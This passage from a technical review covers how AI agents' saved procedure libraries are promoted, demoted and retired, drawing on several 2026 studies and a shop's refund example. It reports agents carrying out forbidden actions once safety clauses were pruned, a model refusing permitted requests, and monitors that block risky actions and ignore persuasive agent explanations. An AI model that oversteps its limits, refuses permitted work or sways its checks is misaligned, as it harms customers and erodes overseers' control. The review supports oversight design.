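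The next experiment bears more directly on promotion. The researchers took each task that a system had completed once, froze what the system had saved, and ran the task three more times with a reworded request and a different starting page. A task counted as kept only if all three runs succeeded. SKILL.nb kept 91.7% of its tasks, ReasoningBank kept 76.2%, and Agent Workflow Memory, which saves outlines of past work, kept 71.6%.

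A kept task had no failed re-runs and every other task had between one and three, so between 2.8% and 8.3% of SKILL.nb's individual re-runs failed, compared with between 7.9% and 23.8% of ReasoningBank's. The refund procedure breaks even at a failure rate of about 3%, so one success would be too little evidence for the shop to promote it, even with the best of these systems. New customers' requests would also vary more than reworded versions of the same request.

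Saved material can make an agent worse over time. When the researchers ran all 812 tasks for five rounds, ReasoningBank's success rate fell from 49.8% to 45.2% and Agent Workflow Memory's from 46.4% to 39.4%. SKILL.nb's rose from 53.7% to 55.7%, an increase small enough to be due to chance. Its rate dipped to 52.0% in the second round, when the system demoted procedures it had created on little evidence late in the first round.

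### When the website changes

El Hattami and colleagues tested how systems performed with saved material after a website changed. Each system learned from 180 tasks on GitLab 15.7. The researchers then froze what it had saved, gave it the same tasks on versions 16.11 and 18.9, and compared the results with those from starting fresh on each new version.

| System | Tasks completed on 18.9, fresh start | Tasks completed on 18.9, using material from 15.7 |
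|---|---|---|
| SKILL.nb | 110 | 111 |
| ReasoningBank | 90 | 70 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 88 | 62 |

The results on version 16.11 were similar. SKILL.nb completed 111 tasks from a fresh start and 108 with its old procedures, while the other two systems each lost more than ten percentage points.

One of the interface changes shows how the fallback can help. In version 15.7, the agent opened a project's history by clicking a link that showed the number of changes. Later versions have a "History" button in a different place. Code that looks for the old link fails, the check detects the failure, and the agent can still find the history using the written method or the intent.

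The shop's switch to a provider that refunds in store credit is harder to catch, because the refund page and the confirmation look the same as before. All the checks would pass unless one tested where the money went. The GitLab test covers changes in how an agent does a task but not changes in what counts as doing it correctly.

### The evidence behind each decision

SKILL.nb makes four decisions about a procedure, each with its own threshold.

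| Decision | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Release the procedure | Number of similar past runs |
| Turn a step into code | Number of validated past runs that support the step |
| Return a step from code to written instructions | Number of accepted repairs to the step |
| Retire the procedure | Repair burden, on a scale from 0 to 1 |

When a procedure reaches a threshold, other language-model agents review it, and the change goes ahead only if the new version passes validation. The reviewing agents can test it on logged runs, on tasks that used to succeed, or in reruns that have no lasting effects. With a release threshold of four, SKILL.nb therefore considers a procedure for release after four similar runs but does not release it automatically.

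The repair burden measures the work needed to keep a procedure running. For each step, the system adds up the tokens (the units of text that language models process) used on accepted repairs. It divides this total by the most tokens used on any single repair in its calibration logs and caps the result at 1. The burden is the average of these results over all the steps.

Suppose the largest repair on record took 40,000 tokens. The step that issues refunds has needed 50,000 tokens of repairs, so it scores 1. The step that writes to the customer has needed 10,000, so it scores 0.25. The other three steps have needed none, so the burden is 1.25/5, or 0.25.

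The cap stops one troublesome step from deciding whether a procedure is retired, but it also limits each step in a five-step procedure to contributing at most 0.2. If the refund step broke every week and the others never did, a retirement threshold of 0.25 would leave the procedure in use. El Hattami and colleagues also warn that a repair that takes few tokens can still be important. For example, adding a missing check of the delivery address might take very few, but several parcels could have gone to the wrong place without it.

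### Choosing thresholds from old logs

Ideally, SKILL.nb would choose the set of released procedures and coded steps that solves

minimise (maintenance cost + running cost), subject to performance loss ≤ reference loss + ε

where ε is a small tolerance. Maintenance cost covers writing, checking and repairing procedures, and running cost covers the work on each task, including retries and fallbacks. El Hattami and colleagues don't solve this directly, because releasing a procedure today changes what the logs will contain tomorrow. They look for good thresholds in past decisions instead.

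The logs record the evidence count at the time of each past decision, the proposed change, the tokens it used and the validation result. To test a release threshold of six, the system finds every proposed release backed by at least six similar runs and counts how many did unacceptable harm in validation. It then calculates the Wilson upper bound on that number as a share of the logged cases. Among the thresholds with a bound of at most 5%, the system picks the one that uses the fewest tokens for maintenance. It ignores the tokens used to run procedures here, because the logs can't show how many a refused procedure would have saved.

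With no harmful changes in the logs, a threshold needs 52 cases to pass, compared with 59 under the exact bound. With one harmful change, it needs 87.

A bigger problem is that the system divides the number of harmful cases the threshold would have let through by all the logged cases, including those it would have kept out. Suppose a very strict threshold would have let through 4 of 100 proposed releases, and one of the 4 was harmful. The recorded rate is 1%, with an upper bound of 4.4%, so the threshold passes even though a quarter of the releases it would have allowed were harmful. The shop wants to know what fraction of the procedures it promotes will turn out badly, so it should divide by the number promoted.

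El Hattami and colleagues mention two other limits. The system tries many thresholds and keeps the best, so the 95% confidence in each bound doesn't apply to the bound for the threshold it picks. The replay also changes one threshold at a time and leaves the rest of the history unchanged, although a different release early on would have changed later runs and repairs.

SKILL.nb sets separate thresholds for different groups of tasks, based on features such as the type of site and the type of action. A group with n logged cases uses a weighted average of its own best threshold and the threshold for all groups pooled together:

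threshold = (n × own threshold + 2 × pooled threshold) / (n + 2)

The system then moves the result to the nearest value that passed the group's own test. The aim is to keep groups with few cases close to the pooled threshold, but this hardly ever happens with the settings in the experiments. A group needs at least 52 cases before any of its own thresholds can pass, and by then the pooled threshold carries only 2/54 of the weight, about 4%. A group with 1 to 51 cases gets no automatic threshold, and the reviewing agents handle its changes. A group with no cases uses the pooled threshold unchanged. SKILL.nb therefore handles a kind of task with ten good results more cautiously than one with no results.

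### Loose, strict and calibrated thresholds

El Hattami and colleagues compared several ways of setting the thresholds. Each version of the system attempted the same 258 of the harder tasks in three rounds.

| Policy | Similar runs before release | Validated runs before a step becomes code | Repairs before a step loses its code | Burden for retirement | Success in round three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
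| Loose | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.50 | 27.1% |
| Strict | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0.25 | About 31% |
| Calibrated by group | From the logs | From the logs | From the logs | From the logs | 38.3% |

The loose policy started at 32.0% and got worse. By the third round, its updates were also causing failures in 22.0% of the re-tested tasks that had previously succeeded, compared with 3.3% for the calibrated policy. The researchers call these failures regressions. The strict policy was stable but barely improved. A pooled policy, which used one set of calibrated thresholds for all groups, did better than both fixed policies but worse than separate thresholds for each group.

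The loose and calibrated policies differ by about 29 tasks, more than luck on individual tasks would normally produce. But the researchers ran each policy on a single sequence of tasks, and a different order might have led to different procedures. The loose and strict policies differ by about 10 tasks, which could easily be chance.

The experiment also can't show how much the release threshold matters, because the loose and strict policies differ in all four thresholds. The loose policy releases procedures sooner and also waits longer to withdraw those that keep breaking. Separating these effects would require comparing a version that releases after four runs with one that releases after eight, with the other three thresholds fixed.

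A further experiment on the same 258 tasks removed one component at a time from the calibrated system. The results suggest that slow withdrawal is at least part of the problem.

| Version | Success | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 38.4% | 3.3% |
| No demotion or retirement | 34.1% | 12.4% |
| No checks before or after steps | 32.6% | 18.6% |
| No fallback from code | 31.0% | 14.7% |
| Written instructions only, no code | 33.3% | 8.8% |

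Turning off demotion and retirement nearly quadrupled the regression rate. Removing the checks did even more damage. The differences in success rate are less certain because the full system's 95% interval (32.6% to 44.4%) overlaps all the others.

An organisation couldn't simply copy the calibrated thresholds. El Hattami and colleagues count tokens and leave out human review, whereas the shop pays $4 for a review and $150 for a wrong refund. The benchmark also resets each website after every task, so a wrongly cancelled order counts as one failed task and harms no customer. Even the best policy failed more than six tasks in ten, far too many for anyone to stop reviewing the work. The experiment compares ways of managing a library when an automatic checker can score every task. It does not establish how good a record should be before a person stops checking.

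### Refusing updates that break something

An update to a procedure can fix one kind of case and break another. El Hattami and colleagues gave each system two attempts to repair saved material that had stopped working. SKILL.nb recovered 72.9% of the failures and ReasoningBank 63.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Regression rates differed more: 4.2% for SKILL.nb, 15.0% for ReasoningBank and 17.0% for Agent Workflow Memory.

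SKILL.nb validates a repair before accepting it, while the other two systems update their material as usual. This probably explains much of the difference. However, the comparison somewhat favours SKILL.nb, because the researchers counted regressions by re-testing tasks that had stored runs, which SKILL.nb can use to validate its repairs. Each system was also re-tested on its own past successes, so the tasks differed between systems.

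Ma, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *FINSKILLOPS*, turn this kind of check into an explicit promotion rule. Most of them have posts at the company SimpleWay.AI. Their system answers questions about the reports that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its procedures are short written instructions with conditions for use, such as matching every figure to the fiscal year in the question. When at least eight failures have the same cause, a language model drafts a procedure to prevent them. The system promotes the draft only if:

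- it raises the share of correct answers on the type of question it should fix;
- every correct answer on a protected set of questions stays correct;
- it never activates on a set of questions outside its scope.

In a study of twelve rounds, the system promoted 6 of 33 proposals. The first promoted proposal reduced errors about the reporting period from 23 to 7 on its test questions. Five proposals failed on the protected set. One of them split questions into several parts, which helped with complicated questions but misdirected the search for evidence on simple ones. Another restricted answers to a single row of a table, so it failed when the correct answer was the sum of several rows.

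Over the twelve rounds, the number of incomplete or wrong answers on a separate set of 200 questions fell from 40 to 25. Ma and colleagues caution that they can't attribute all of the improvement to the procedures, because they also changed how the system chooses procedures and diagnoses failures, and they looked at results on the 200 questions after every round.

A more controlled experiment removed the protected-set check and kept the models, search system and questions the same. A language model compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it 5 if correct, 3 if partly correct, 1 if wrong and 0 if the system gave no usable answer.

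| Version | Average score on 114 questions | Gain on targeted questions | Protected answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.55 | 62 points | 0 |
| No protected-set check | 4.32 | 78 points | 3 |
| No procedures | 3.70 | None | 0 |

The gain is the average percentage-point increase in correct answers to the questions each promoted procedure was meant to fix. Without the check, the promoted procedures looked better on those questions, but the system did worse overall. A shop could make the same mistake by testing a new refund procedure only on the cases that prompted it. The evidence is weaker outside this set of questions. On two public benchmarks, the check raised the average score by 0.11 and 0.09, but both confidence intervals include zero.

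A procedure can pass the protected set and still do harm. The set in the twelve-round study had 120 questions, 90 of which the system had previously answered correctly. Ninety unchanged answers rule out only a breakage rate above 3.3% under the zero-failure bound. A procedure that breaks 1% of correct answers would pass about 40% of the time. The test can also reject a harmless procedure if the model's answers vary between runs, since one changed verdict is enough to fail it.

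The check is still worth running. The shop could keep a file of 90 past refunds whose correct outcomes the supervisor has confirmed, and try each new version of the procedure on them in a test copy of its order system. This would cost little and involve no customers. It would not replace reviews of new refunds, because the file can't contain a problem that nobody has met yet.

Ma and colleagues also planned for a financial expert to review high-risk or unclear proposals. No expert was available, so the system treated that review as passed, and decisions depended on automatic checks and a language model's scores. On a sample of 150 answers, the model's judgements of whether an answer was correct matched those of each of two research team members about 91% to 92% of the time. An organisation that requires a person's approval should instead hold proposals by default until someone can review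 them.

### Learning from successful and failed runs

The value of a procedure also depends on the runs behind it. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, using 8,135 records of agents doing command-line and other computer tasks. For each task, they took five earlier runs with a known mix of successes and failures, wrote a procedure from them, and separately cleaned up the logs for the agent to read directly. The agent then attempted the same task again.

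The experiments used two agents, one running GPT-5.3-Codex and the other Gemini 3.1 Pro, on three benchmarks. The table averages the six combinations of agent and benchmark with equal weight. Without any saved material, the average success rate was 53.0%.

| Successful runs among the five | With a written procedure | With cleaned logs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73.8% | 56.8% |
| 4 | 69.2% | 57.4% |
| 3 | 68.3% | 60.2% |
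| 2 | 65.7% | 58.0% |
| 1 | 62.8% | 51.0% |
| 0 | 45.7% | 46.2% |

Procedures written entirely from failures made the agent worse in all six combinations, while those written from five successes always helped. This supports requiring at least one verified success before saving a procedure, as Zep does. More successes helped on average, but the best mix varied. On one benchmark, the GPT agent did better with three successes and two failures than with five successes. Each failure replaced a success, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding failures to the same number of successes would help.

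These gains were measured on the tasks that supplied the procedures, so they may be larger than the gains on new tasks. They were also smaller in 528 sets of matched runs across all the mixtures, where the success rate was 61.9% with a procedure, 59.1% without saved material and 55.9% with cleaned logs.

Procedures work much better when the model writing them knows which runs succeeded. In one comparison with three successes and two failures, the Gemini agent's success rate was 74.6% when the writer had this information, 40.0% when it didn't, and 50.0% with no procedure. So if the supervisor mistakenly approves a wrong refund, the error may end up in the next version of the procedure.

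A language model sorted the matched runs by what had gone right or wrong. Procedures almost eliminated failures in setting up software, which fell from 5.3% of runs to 0.2%. They only slightly reduced faulty reasoning about the problem (8.3% to 7.4%) and cases where the agent inspected its work without running it (12.5% to 11.7%). Procedures also introduced a new kind of failure, in which the agent misapplied or ignored the procedure. This happened in 10.0% of the runs with a procedure. In many of these cases the advice was plausible, but the agent followed it mechanically or missed a condition.

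Agents also open procedures that don't fit the task. Jiang, Huang and colleagues gave agents libraries of between 5 and 100 procedures. Of the procedures the agents used, the share that were right for the task fell from 29.6% with the smallest libraries to 3.3% with the largest. The success rate did not fall with it (36.4% with the smallest and 39.3% with the largest), perhaps because related procedures still helped somewhat and the agents often opened the right one along with several others.

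Opening the wrong procedure may do no harm in a benchmark, but a shop's refund procedure can move money. Even if its record contains only real double charges, the agent might also apply it, once nobody is reviewing, to a customer who is disputing a subscription renewal. Before promoting the procedure, the shop should therefore test the agent on requests that only resemble a double charge and check whether it avoids using the procedure.

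## Experiments on when to demote or retire a procedure

A procedure that passed every test before promotion may later have to be demoted to trial or retired from the library. Each of the three main reasons for this needs different evidence.

| Reason for withdrawal | Example at the shop | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure fails | It cancels orders that customers wanted | Errors in reviewed runs |
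| Its environment has changed | The new payment provider refunds in store credit | Runs on the new system |
| The model no longer needs it | A new model handles double charges correctly without the file | Runs without the procedure |

Counting failures works for a procedure that cancels orders by mistake. It detects a change of provider only after some customers have received the wrong kind of refund. It never detects that the model no longer needs a procedure, because those runs keep succeeding.

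### Rules that count failures

Zhang and colleagues' robot library retires a procedure after ten uses if its success rate is at most 0.2. A procedure that never works therefore fails ten times before the library retires it. Ten failures do little harm in a simulator, but ten wrong refunds would cost the shop $1,500. A procedure that succeeds 30% of the time has only a 38% chance of being retired at its tenth use.

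A simple alternative is to withdraw a procedure after three failures in a row. The average wait follows from the formula for clean runs in a row, with successes and failures swapped. For a failure rate of e, it is

(1 − e³) / ((1 − e) × e³)

| Failure rate | Average runs until three failures in a row | Chance that the robot rule retires it at the tenth use |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | About 128,000 | Almost none |
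| 10% | 1,110 | Almost none |
| 50% | 14 | 5% |
| 70% | 6 | 38% |
| 100% | 3 | 100% |

Whether 1,110 runs is too few or too many depends on the work. If 90% reliability is good enough, the rule wrongly withdraws a sound procedure about once in 1,110 runs. An organisation with 50 such procedures, each running 400 times a month, would wrongly withdraw about 18 a month. But the shop's refund procedure breaks even at a failure rate of about 3%, so 10% is far too high. The shop would make about 111 wrong refunds, costing nearly $17,000, before the rule led it to withdraw the procedure.

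The rule also depends on someone checking every run. If the supervisor checks one refund in ten, they would see three failures in a row only after about 11,100 refunds, or more than two years. At the same checking rate, Dodge's plan would return to full checking after about 111 refunds, because it requires only one sampled failure. Requiring a streak of failures suits procedures that have broken completely, but it is a poor way to notice that a good procedure has become mediocre.

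### Why the demotion threshold is lower

*SKILLFORGE* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains an agent and maintains its library of procedures at the same time. SkillForge calls a procedure "stable" once it has at least 30 uses and a success rate of at least 0.7. A stable procedure returns to the ordinary "active" state if its success rate falls below 0.5. The system retires an active procedure if its success rate is below 0.4 after at least 20 uses, or after at least 50 uses if the procedure came from the starting library.

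The gap between the promotion threshold of 0.7 and the demotion threshold of 0.5 stops procedures from being repeatedly promoted and demoted by luck. Suppose a procedure has succeeded in 21 of 30 uses, which is exactly 0.7. If the system also demoted below 0.7, the next failure would demote the procedure and a few successes would restore it. With the threshold at 0.5, demotion would take 13 failures in a row. The problem is worse with short records. If MSCE, which can promote after one success, also used its threshold of 0.6 for demotion, a failure on the second run would lower the smoothed rate to 0.5 and undo the promotion.

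The gap causes a delay, which can be very long if the success rate covers a procedure's whole history, as it does in SkillForge. SkillForge's training lasts only 200 steps, so its records stay fairly short. At the shop, six months of refunds at 98% success would give 2,352 successes in 2,400 runs. If every refund failed after the change of provider, it would take 2,305 wrong refunds to bring the lifetime rate below 0.5.

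The shop can avoid this by giving old runs less weight. If it multiplies the old counts of runs and successes by 0.99 each time a new result arrives, the same collapse would bring the rate below 0.5 after 67 refunds. That is still too many for the shop, but the lifetime average would take more than 30 times as many. But the discounted number of runs never exceeds 100, so a procedure can't keep building a stronger record.

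### Automatic demotion and human promotion

*The Digital Apprentice* requires a person to authorise a promotion but lets software demote an agent automatically. The shop's costs support this difference. If the software wrongly demotes a procedure that fails 2% of the time, the supervisor needs about 286 reviews to reach 100 clean runs again. Each review costs the shop $1.30 more than letting the refund through unreviewed, after counting the errors she catches, so the wrongful demotion costs about $370.

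If the procedure has started to fail 10% of the time, each unreviewed refund costs $9.50 more than a reviewed one. Waiting for a person to approve the demotion would cost more than $370 after 39 refunds, or about three days. The shop should therefore demote first and investigate afterwards. Unlike a mistaken demotion, a mistaken promotion has no limit on its cost, because nobody may be checking the runs that would reveal it.

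This argument applies to demotion but not retirement. If the payment system breaks down for an hour, every procedure that uses it may fail several times in a row. Automatic demotion sends their requests to the supervisor, who can see what has happened, whereas automatic retirement removes sound procedures, and someone then has to notice they are missing and restore them. MSCE archives procedures instead of deleting them, which is a useful precaution.

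Automatic demotion also needs someone available to do the reviews. A fault in a shared system could demote 20 procedures at once and leave the supervisor with thousands of requests to review. The shop should decide beforehand which requests can wait and which the agent should refuse.

### Why procedures fail after a good start

Ge and colleagues published a record of 318 procedure retirements from agents that did household tasks in a text-based simulation, shopped on a test website or answered questions by searching. On average, the retired procedures had reached a peak success rate of 67% and then lost 28 percentage points. Of these procedures, 57.2% had once been stable. A good record at one time was therefore limited evidence of good performance later, at least while the model was changing.

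Two people sorted the retirements by cause.

| Cause | Share of retirements |
|---|---|
| Steps in too rigid an order | 74.5% |
| Too specific | 9.4% |
| Specialised too early | 5.0% |
| Called for an action that doesn't exist | 4.1% |
| Model no longer needed it | 3.1% |
| Other causes | 3.8% |

One household procedure had the agent pick up the target object before going to any furniture. It failed when the task required finding the lamp first, and succeeded only 24% of the time overall. Another had the agent click a "Description" tab that didn't exist on the shopping site. The shop's refund procedure could fail like the household one if the agent always looked up the payment before asking which order the customer meant.

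The 3.1% figure is weak evidence of how often a model outgrows its procedures. SkillForge mostly retires procedures with low success rates, but a procedure the model no longer needs can have a very high success rate and would then usually stay in the library as stable. The causes are also partly a matter of judgement, since the two people who assigned them agreed only moderately before discussing their differences. Ge and colleagues pooled the retirements from several training runs, including runs with altered settings, and some of the retirements were caused by a limit on the size of the library.

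Retirement raised the success rate slightly, from 91.4% to 92.4% on household tasks and from 75.9% to 78.4% on shopping tasks. On household tasks, changing the retirement threshold from 0.4 to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.6 lowered the success rate by at most 1.4 points, or about two of the 130 test tasks. All the experiments used a small model with 7 billion parameters and one training run per setting. The results give no strong reason to prefer 0.4 to the other thresholds.

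SkillForge also gives every procedure the agent loaded, up to six, the same credit for a success, so a useless procedure can keep a good record if it is loaded alongside useful ones. When Ge and colleagues instead estimated the effect of leaving out each procedure separately, 93% of retirement decisions stayed the same.

### Testing whether a procedure causes harm

*Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a randomised experiment to estimate each procedure's effect separately. During training, the paper's system, TrackRL, has the agent attempt the same task several times. For each attempt, TrackRL decides at random whether to include each relevant procedure. The difference in success rates with and without a procedure estimates its benefit, which the paper calls utility.

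Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times, five with a procedure and three without. If four of the five succeed but only one of the three, the estimated benefit is 80% − 33%, or 47 percentage points. Eight attempts are weak evidence, so TrackRL combines many such comparisons, gives more weight to the larger and more balanced ones, and reduces the weight of old results as the model changes. It doesn't remove a new procedure until that procedure has enough comparisons.

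After that, TrackRL removes a procedure as harmful if

u + λ × SE(u) < 0

where u is the estimated benefit, SE(u) is its standard error and λ determines how sure the system must be. Even an optimistic estimate of the benefit must be negative. In one example, TrackRL removed a procedure when its estimated effect was −11 percentage points. It kept another after 310 comparisons because the estimated benefit was 7 points and the whole confidence interval was above zero.

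TrackRL uses a different test to find general task procedures that the model has outgrown. The procedure's estimated benefit must be zero or less. A cautious lower estimate of the model's success rate without the procedure must also reach both a fixed minimum and the model's usual rate on similar tasks when it has no such procedures at all. One procedure retired this way had an estimated benefit of zero, and the model's success rate without it had risen to 97%.

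Zhu and colleagues also trained a version that never removed procedures from its library. On household tasks of the kinds seen in training, it succeeded 71.9% of the time with the library, compared with 78.1% for the full system. The gap was much larger when the agents worked without their libraries, at 53.1% compared with 72.7%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that keeping every procedure made the model depend on them. Because this version turned off all removals together, including those that kept the library small, the comparison can't show which test for removal helped.

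TrackRL permanently excludes harmful procedures and rejects new ones that are too similar to them. This stops the agent from relearning the same bad method. But each repeated check adds to the risk of a wrong verdict. If λ were 2, a procedure with no effect would have about a 2% chance of failing any single check. A permanent ban should therefore require stronger evidence than an ordinary removal. The similarity test could also reject a corrected version of a banned procedure. If the refund procedure were harmful only because it never checked the delivery address, adding that step might change just one line, leaving the new file nearly identical to the banned one.

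### When the model no longer needs a procedure

A procedure can have no measurable benefit either because the model already does the task well without it or because the procedure fails to correct the model's mistakes. Suppose a new model handles 98% of double charges correctly with or without the refund file, and gets 90% of tax invoices wrong with or without the invoice file. The shop can do without the refund file but needs to repair the invoice file.

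In *Beyond Gain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested 1,251 publicly available procedures. For each one, a language model wrote a task meant to require the procedure's content, along with a checklist for the result. Their main test model, Qwen3.6-27B, attempted each task three times with the procedure and three times without it. They recommend retiring a procedure when the average score without it is at least 0.8.

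A model may score well without the procedure only because the task was too easy. Wang and colleagues therefore accept a high unaided score only if the procedure raises some other model's score by more than 0.1. Nearly half the tasks with unaided scores of at least 0.8 failed this check. The shop would be misled by easy tasks if it tested a new model only on obvious double clicks and concluded that the model no longer needed instructions about gift vouchers.

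Wang and colleagues compared their 0.8 rule with a published rule that retires a procedure when its benefit is close to zero. For procedures with two test tasks, they applied the rules to one task and used the other to find cases where the model failed both with and without the procedure. The published rule retired the procedure in 45% of these cases, and the 0.8 rule did so in 14%. There were only 29 cases, so the percentages are uncertain.

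They then deleted procedures from SkillsBench, the test suite on which human-written procedures had helped and self-written ones had not. Their rule retired 18 procedures, and average reward rose by an estimated 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2.4 to a gain of 2.7. Deleting every procedure lowered it by 19.1 points. Some procedures are therefore safe to remove even when the library as a whole is valuable.

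The experiment doesn't show that the 0.8 rule gives better results than the other rules. The published rule retired 31 procedures, and its estimated loss of 0.6 points was also too small to distinguish from zero. The 18 retirements affected only 17 of the 81 tasks, so the average across all tasks doesn't rule out a loss of up to about 11 points on those 17.

Testing procedures on different tasks helped more than repeating the same task. Wang and colleagues estimate that running one task three times would misclassify 16.1% of the procedures, while running three tasks once each would misclassify 11.4%.

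Even a correct verdict of this kind doesn't justify letting the agent work unreviewed. A model that passes 80% of the checks without a procedure is still far below the roughly 97% reliability the shop requires. If the shop removes the refund file, the agent should return to trial use and build a new record, because the old one covers only refunds made with the file.

### Failures caused by the environment

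*SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tested what happens to saved procedures when websites change. It used 355 tasks on GitLab, the online-shop software Magento and the publishing software WordPress. Four kinds of agent learned procedures on an older version or design of each site, then attempted the same tasks on both the old and new sites. In some tests, the researchers also changed the page structure or added pop-ups that blocked the agent's clicks.

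Across both versions, the average success rate was 41.0% without these extra changes, 35.2% with altered page structure and 18.7% with pop-ups. Calls to saved procedures failed 9.8%, 16.7% and 27.6% of the time in the same three conditions. But the old procedures may not explain most of the fall in success, because agents seldom used them. On the new versions with pop-ups, one agent, ASI, called a saved procedure about 0.05 times per task, or about 18 times across all its procedures over all 355 tasks.

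With so few calls, a rule that requires ten uses would rarely trigger. An organisation that knows a website has changed should therefore test the affected procedures directly. At the shop, the supervisor could put a few refunds through the new payment provider and check where the money went before any customer's refund depended on it.

Some failures call for handling the obstacle better and leaving the library unchanged. Chen and colleagues kept ASI's saved procedures the same but added a method that looks at the current page, proposes actions and picks one that is likely to work there. The success rate rose from 26.7% to 33.2% on the old versions with pop-ups, and from 37.9% to 41.3% over all six conditions. Retiring a procedure because of a pop-up would discard instructions that may work again once the agent closes the pop-up.

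A temporary obstacle still justifies demotion if it causes harmful errors. If a slow confirmation page leads to double refunds, the supervisor should review refunds until someone fixes the problem, but the procedure can stay in the library.

### Procedures that also set limits

A procedure may contain both instructions for a task and rules about what the agent is allowed to do. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (Zhan, Ma and Haddadi, 2026) shows that ordinary performance tests can lead an organisation to delete those rules by mistake.

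One study tested 12 procedures for actions such as unlocking doors, changing the heating and streaming video from cameras. For each of four models, a program removed one clause at a time and kept the deletion if the model still completed permitted requests nearly as often. This removed between 94.5% and 97.9% of the clauses. In 31 of the 48 combinations of model and procedure, the program removed every clause.

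The living-room camera procedure had 40 clauses, one of which required recent consent from every resident before the agent could stream video. The tests used only requests where everyone had consented, so deleting this clause made no difference to the results. The program deleted all 40 clauses for Google's Gemma4:31b.

Zhan and colleagues then repeated the requests with one fact changed, such as a resident's consent, so that the action was no longer allowed. The agents carried out 38 of 432 forbidden requests with the full procedures and 265 with the shortened ones.

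Putting the missing conditions back into the instructions reduced the number to 29, and moving them into separate software that checked each action reduced it to zero. But with the software, GPT-5.6-sol completed only 27 of 36 permitted requests, compared with 34 with the full procedure. The software did not block any permitted request that the model proposed. The uncompleted requests never reached it, mostly because the model refused them.

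A shortened procedure passes the proposed retirement test if it completes permitted requests at a rate within 10 percentage points of the original and allows no forbidden actions. The software check combined with instructions about who was responsible for what passed for all four models. GPT-5.6-sol completed 31 of 36 permitted requests and would have failed with one more refusal.

No forbidden actions occurred in 108 attempts per model. This would exclude a rate above 2.7% if the attempts were independent, but they were repeated requests from only 12 procedures. The main experiment also used simulated devices. A small test with a real camera confirmed that requests could reach the device and that the software check could stop them.

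The shop would face the same problem if its refund file required the supervisor's approval for refunds above $500. A new model might handle every test refund correctly without the file, and the shop might then delete the file and lose the limit. The shop should put the limit in its payment software and test it with refunds above $500 before shortening or retiring the procedure.

### What should void a record

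An execution record describes a specific procedure, model and set of tools. If any of these changes, the old runs can become poor evidence about the next run.

| Change | What the shop should do |
|---|---|
| New or updated model | Start a new record for that model |
| Edited procedure | Start a new record for that version |
| Changed tool or website | Test and re-trial every procedure that uses it |
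| New rule about what counts as correct | Recheck old outcomes under the new rule, then re-trial if needed |
| Verifier found to be unreliable | Discard the outcomes it confirmed until someone rechecks them |

There is good evidence that a new model needs its own record. Wang and colleagues asked whether each of four models still needed each procedure, and the answer differed between any two models for 14% to 23% of the procedures. Zhan and colleagues compared giving models full procedures with giving them only the task and a description of the tools. The full procedures raised GPT-5.6-sol's completion of permitted requests by 17 percentage points and lowered Gemma4:31b's by 8. A stronger model's record therefore can't replace a weaker one's, and upgrading the model can make a helpful procedure harmful.

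Small edits can also change how often a procedure succeeds. SkillForge tested two rewrites of a household procedure that told the agent to pick up an object as soon as it saw it. The version that added a check of the agent's inventory succeeded 70% of the time, while the version that fixed the order of the steps fell to 24%. SkillForge starts every rewritten procedure in trial with no record, which is the right default.

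It is simpler and safer for the shop to start the new trial from zero than to save reviews by giving old runs a tenth of their normal weight. At that weight, 100 old clean runs would save only ten new reviews, while 2,400 would replace the new trial entirely. For a good refund procedure, the new trial costs about $370 more than leaving the refunds unreviewed.

Frequent changes make this harder. A procedure that fails 2% of the time takes about three weeks on average to reach 100 clean runs. If the provider updated the model every month, the procedure would be in trial most of the time. Where the provider allows it, the shop can stay on a fixed version and upgrade less often. It can also run each new version on its file of confirmed past refunds and, if the results don't change, use a low cap while the new record grows. This second option adds some risk, so it suits reversible actions better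 than payments the shop can't recover.

An automatic reset works only if the log records which versions of the model, procedure file and tools each run used. Otherwise, the shop may combine 50 clean runs from before an update with 50 from after it and conclude that it has 100 clean runs of the same procedure.

### When a retired procedure may return

When a withdrawn procedure can return should depend on why it was withdrawn. A procedure that failed because of a faulty step should return only as a corrected version. One that stopped working because a website changed can return if someone repairs it or the old interface comes back. One that was withdrawn because the model no longer needed it may become useful again after a switch to a cheaper model. All returning procedures should start again in trial use.

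A retired procedure has no new runs, so ordinary use can't show that retiring it was a mistake. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend making retirement reversible and limiting it to one model, so that others can still use the procedure. TrackRL lets the agent relearn a procedure it had stopped needing if the model later loses the ability to do the task. The new version starts without the old statistics and goes through the same tests as any other candidate.

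When the shop changes models, it could also test retired procedures by having the agent answer past requests rather than handle live orders. If the refund procedure now helps, the supervisor can put it back on trial.

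## How people review runs and take over when a procedure fails

Demotion sends a procedure's future requests to a person, but a run can fail halfway through, after the agent has changed something, and someone then has to take over that run. The shop needs a trigger that stops the agent, a safe state to pause in, the evidence collected so far, a named person with authority to act, and a way to add the result to the execution record.

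### One failed refund

Suppose a customer writes that the shop charged her twice for a coffee grinder. The agent finds two orders, cancels the second and asks the payment provider for a refund, but no confirmation arrives. The refund may have gone through, so trying again could refund her twice.

The shop's software stops the run after 60 seconds without a confirmation. Other triggers suit other kinds of failure. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair faults in Microsoft's Azure cloud network. They pass an incident to an engineer when their confidence is low, when the incident looks unlike earlier ones, or when the repair could affect too many devices. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an automated check that can block risky actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent stops and calls a person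 after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in one session. If nobody is there, the program shuts down.

A shutdown alone would leave the shop's customer with a cancelled order and perhaps no refund, so the software also blocks further refunds on her account, keeps the second grinder reserved and holds the first parcel in the warehouse. Malik's system copies a device's settings before changing them so it can restore them if the repair fails. The shop can't restore a payment this way, so it has to pause before any second attempt.

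The supervisor receives the customer's message, both orders, a timed list of the agent's actions and the reference number of the refund request. The agent's own explanation comes last, because a confident one could stop the supervisor from looking further. Anthropic removes such explanations from the input to its automated check, because a persuasive one could cause the check to approve a bad action.

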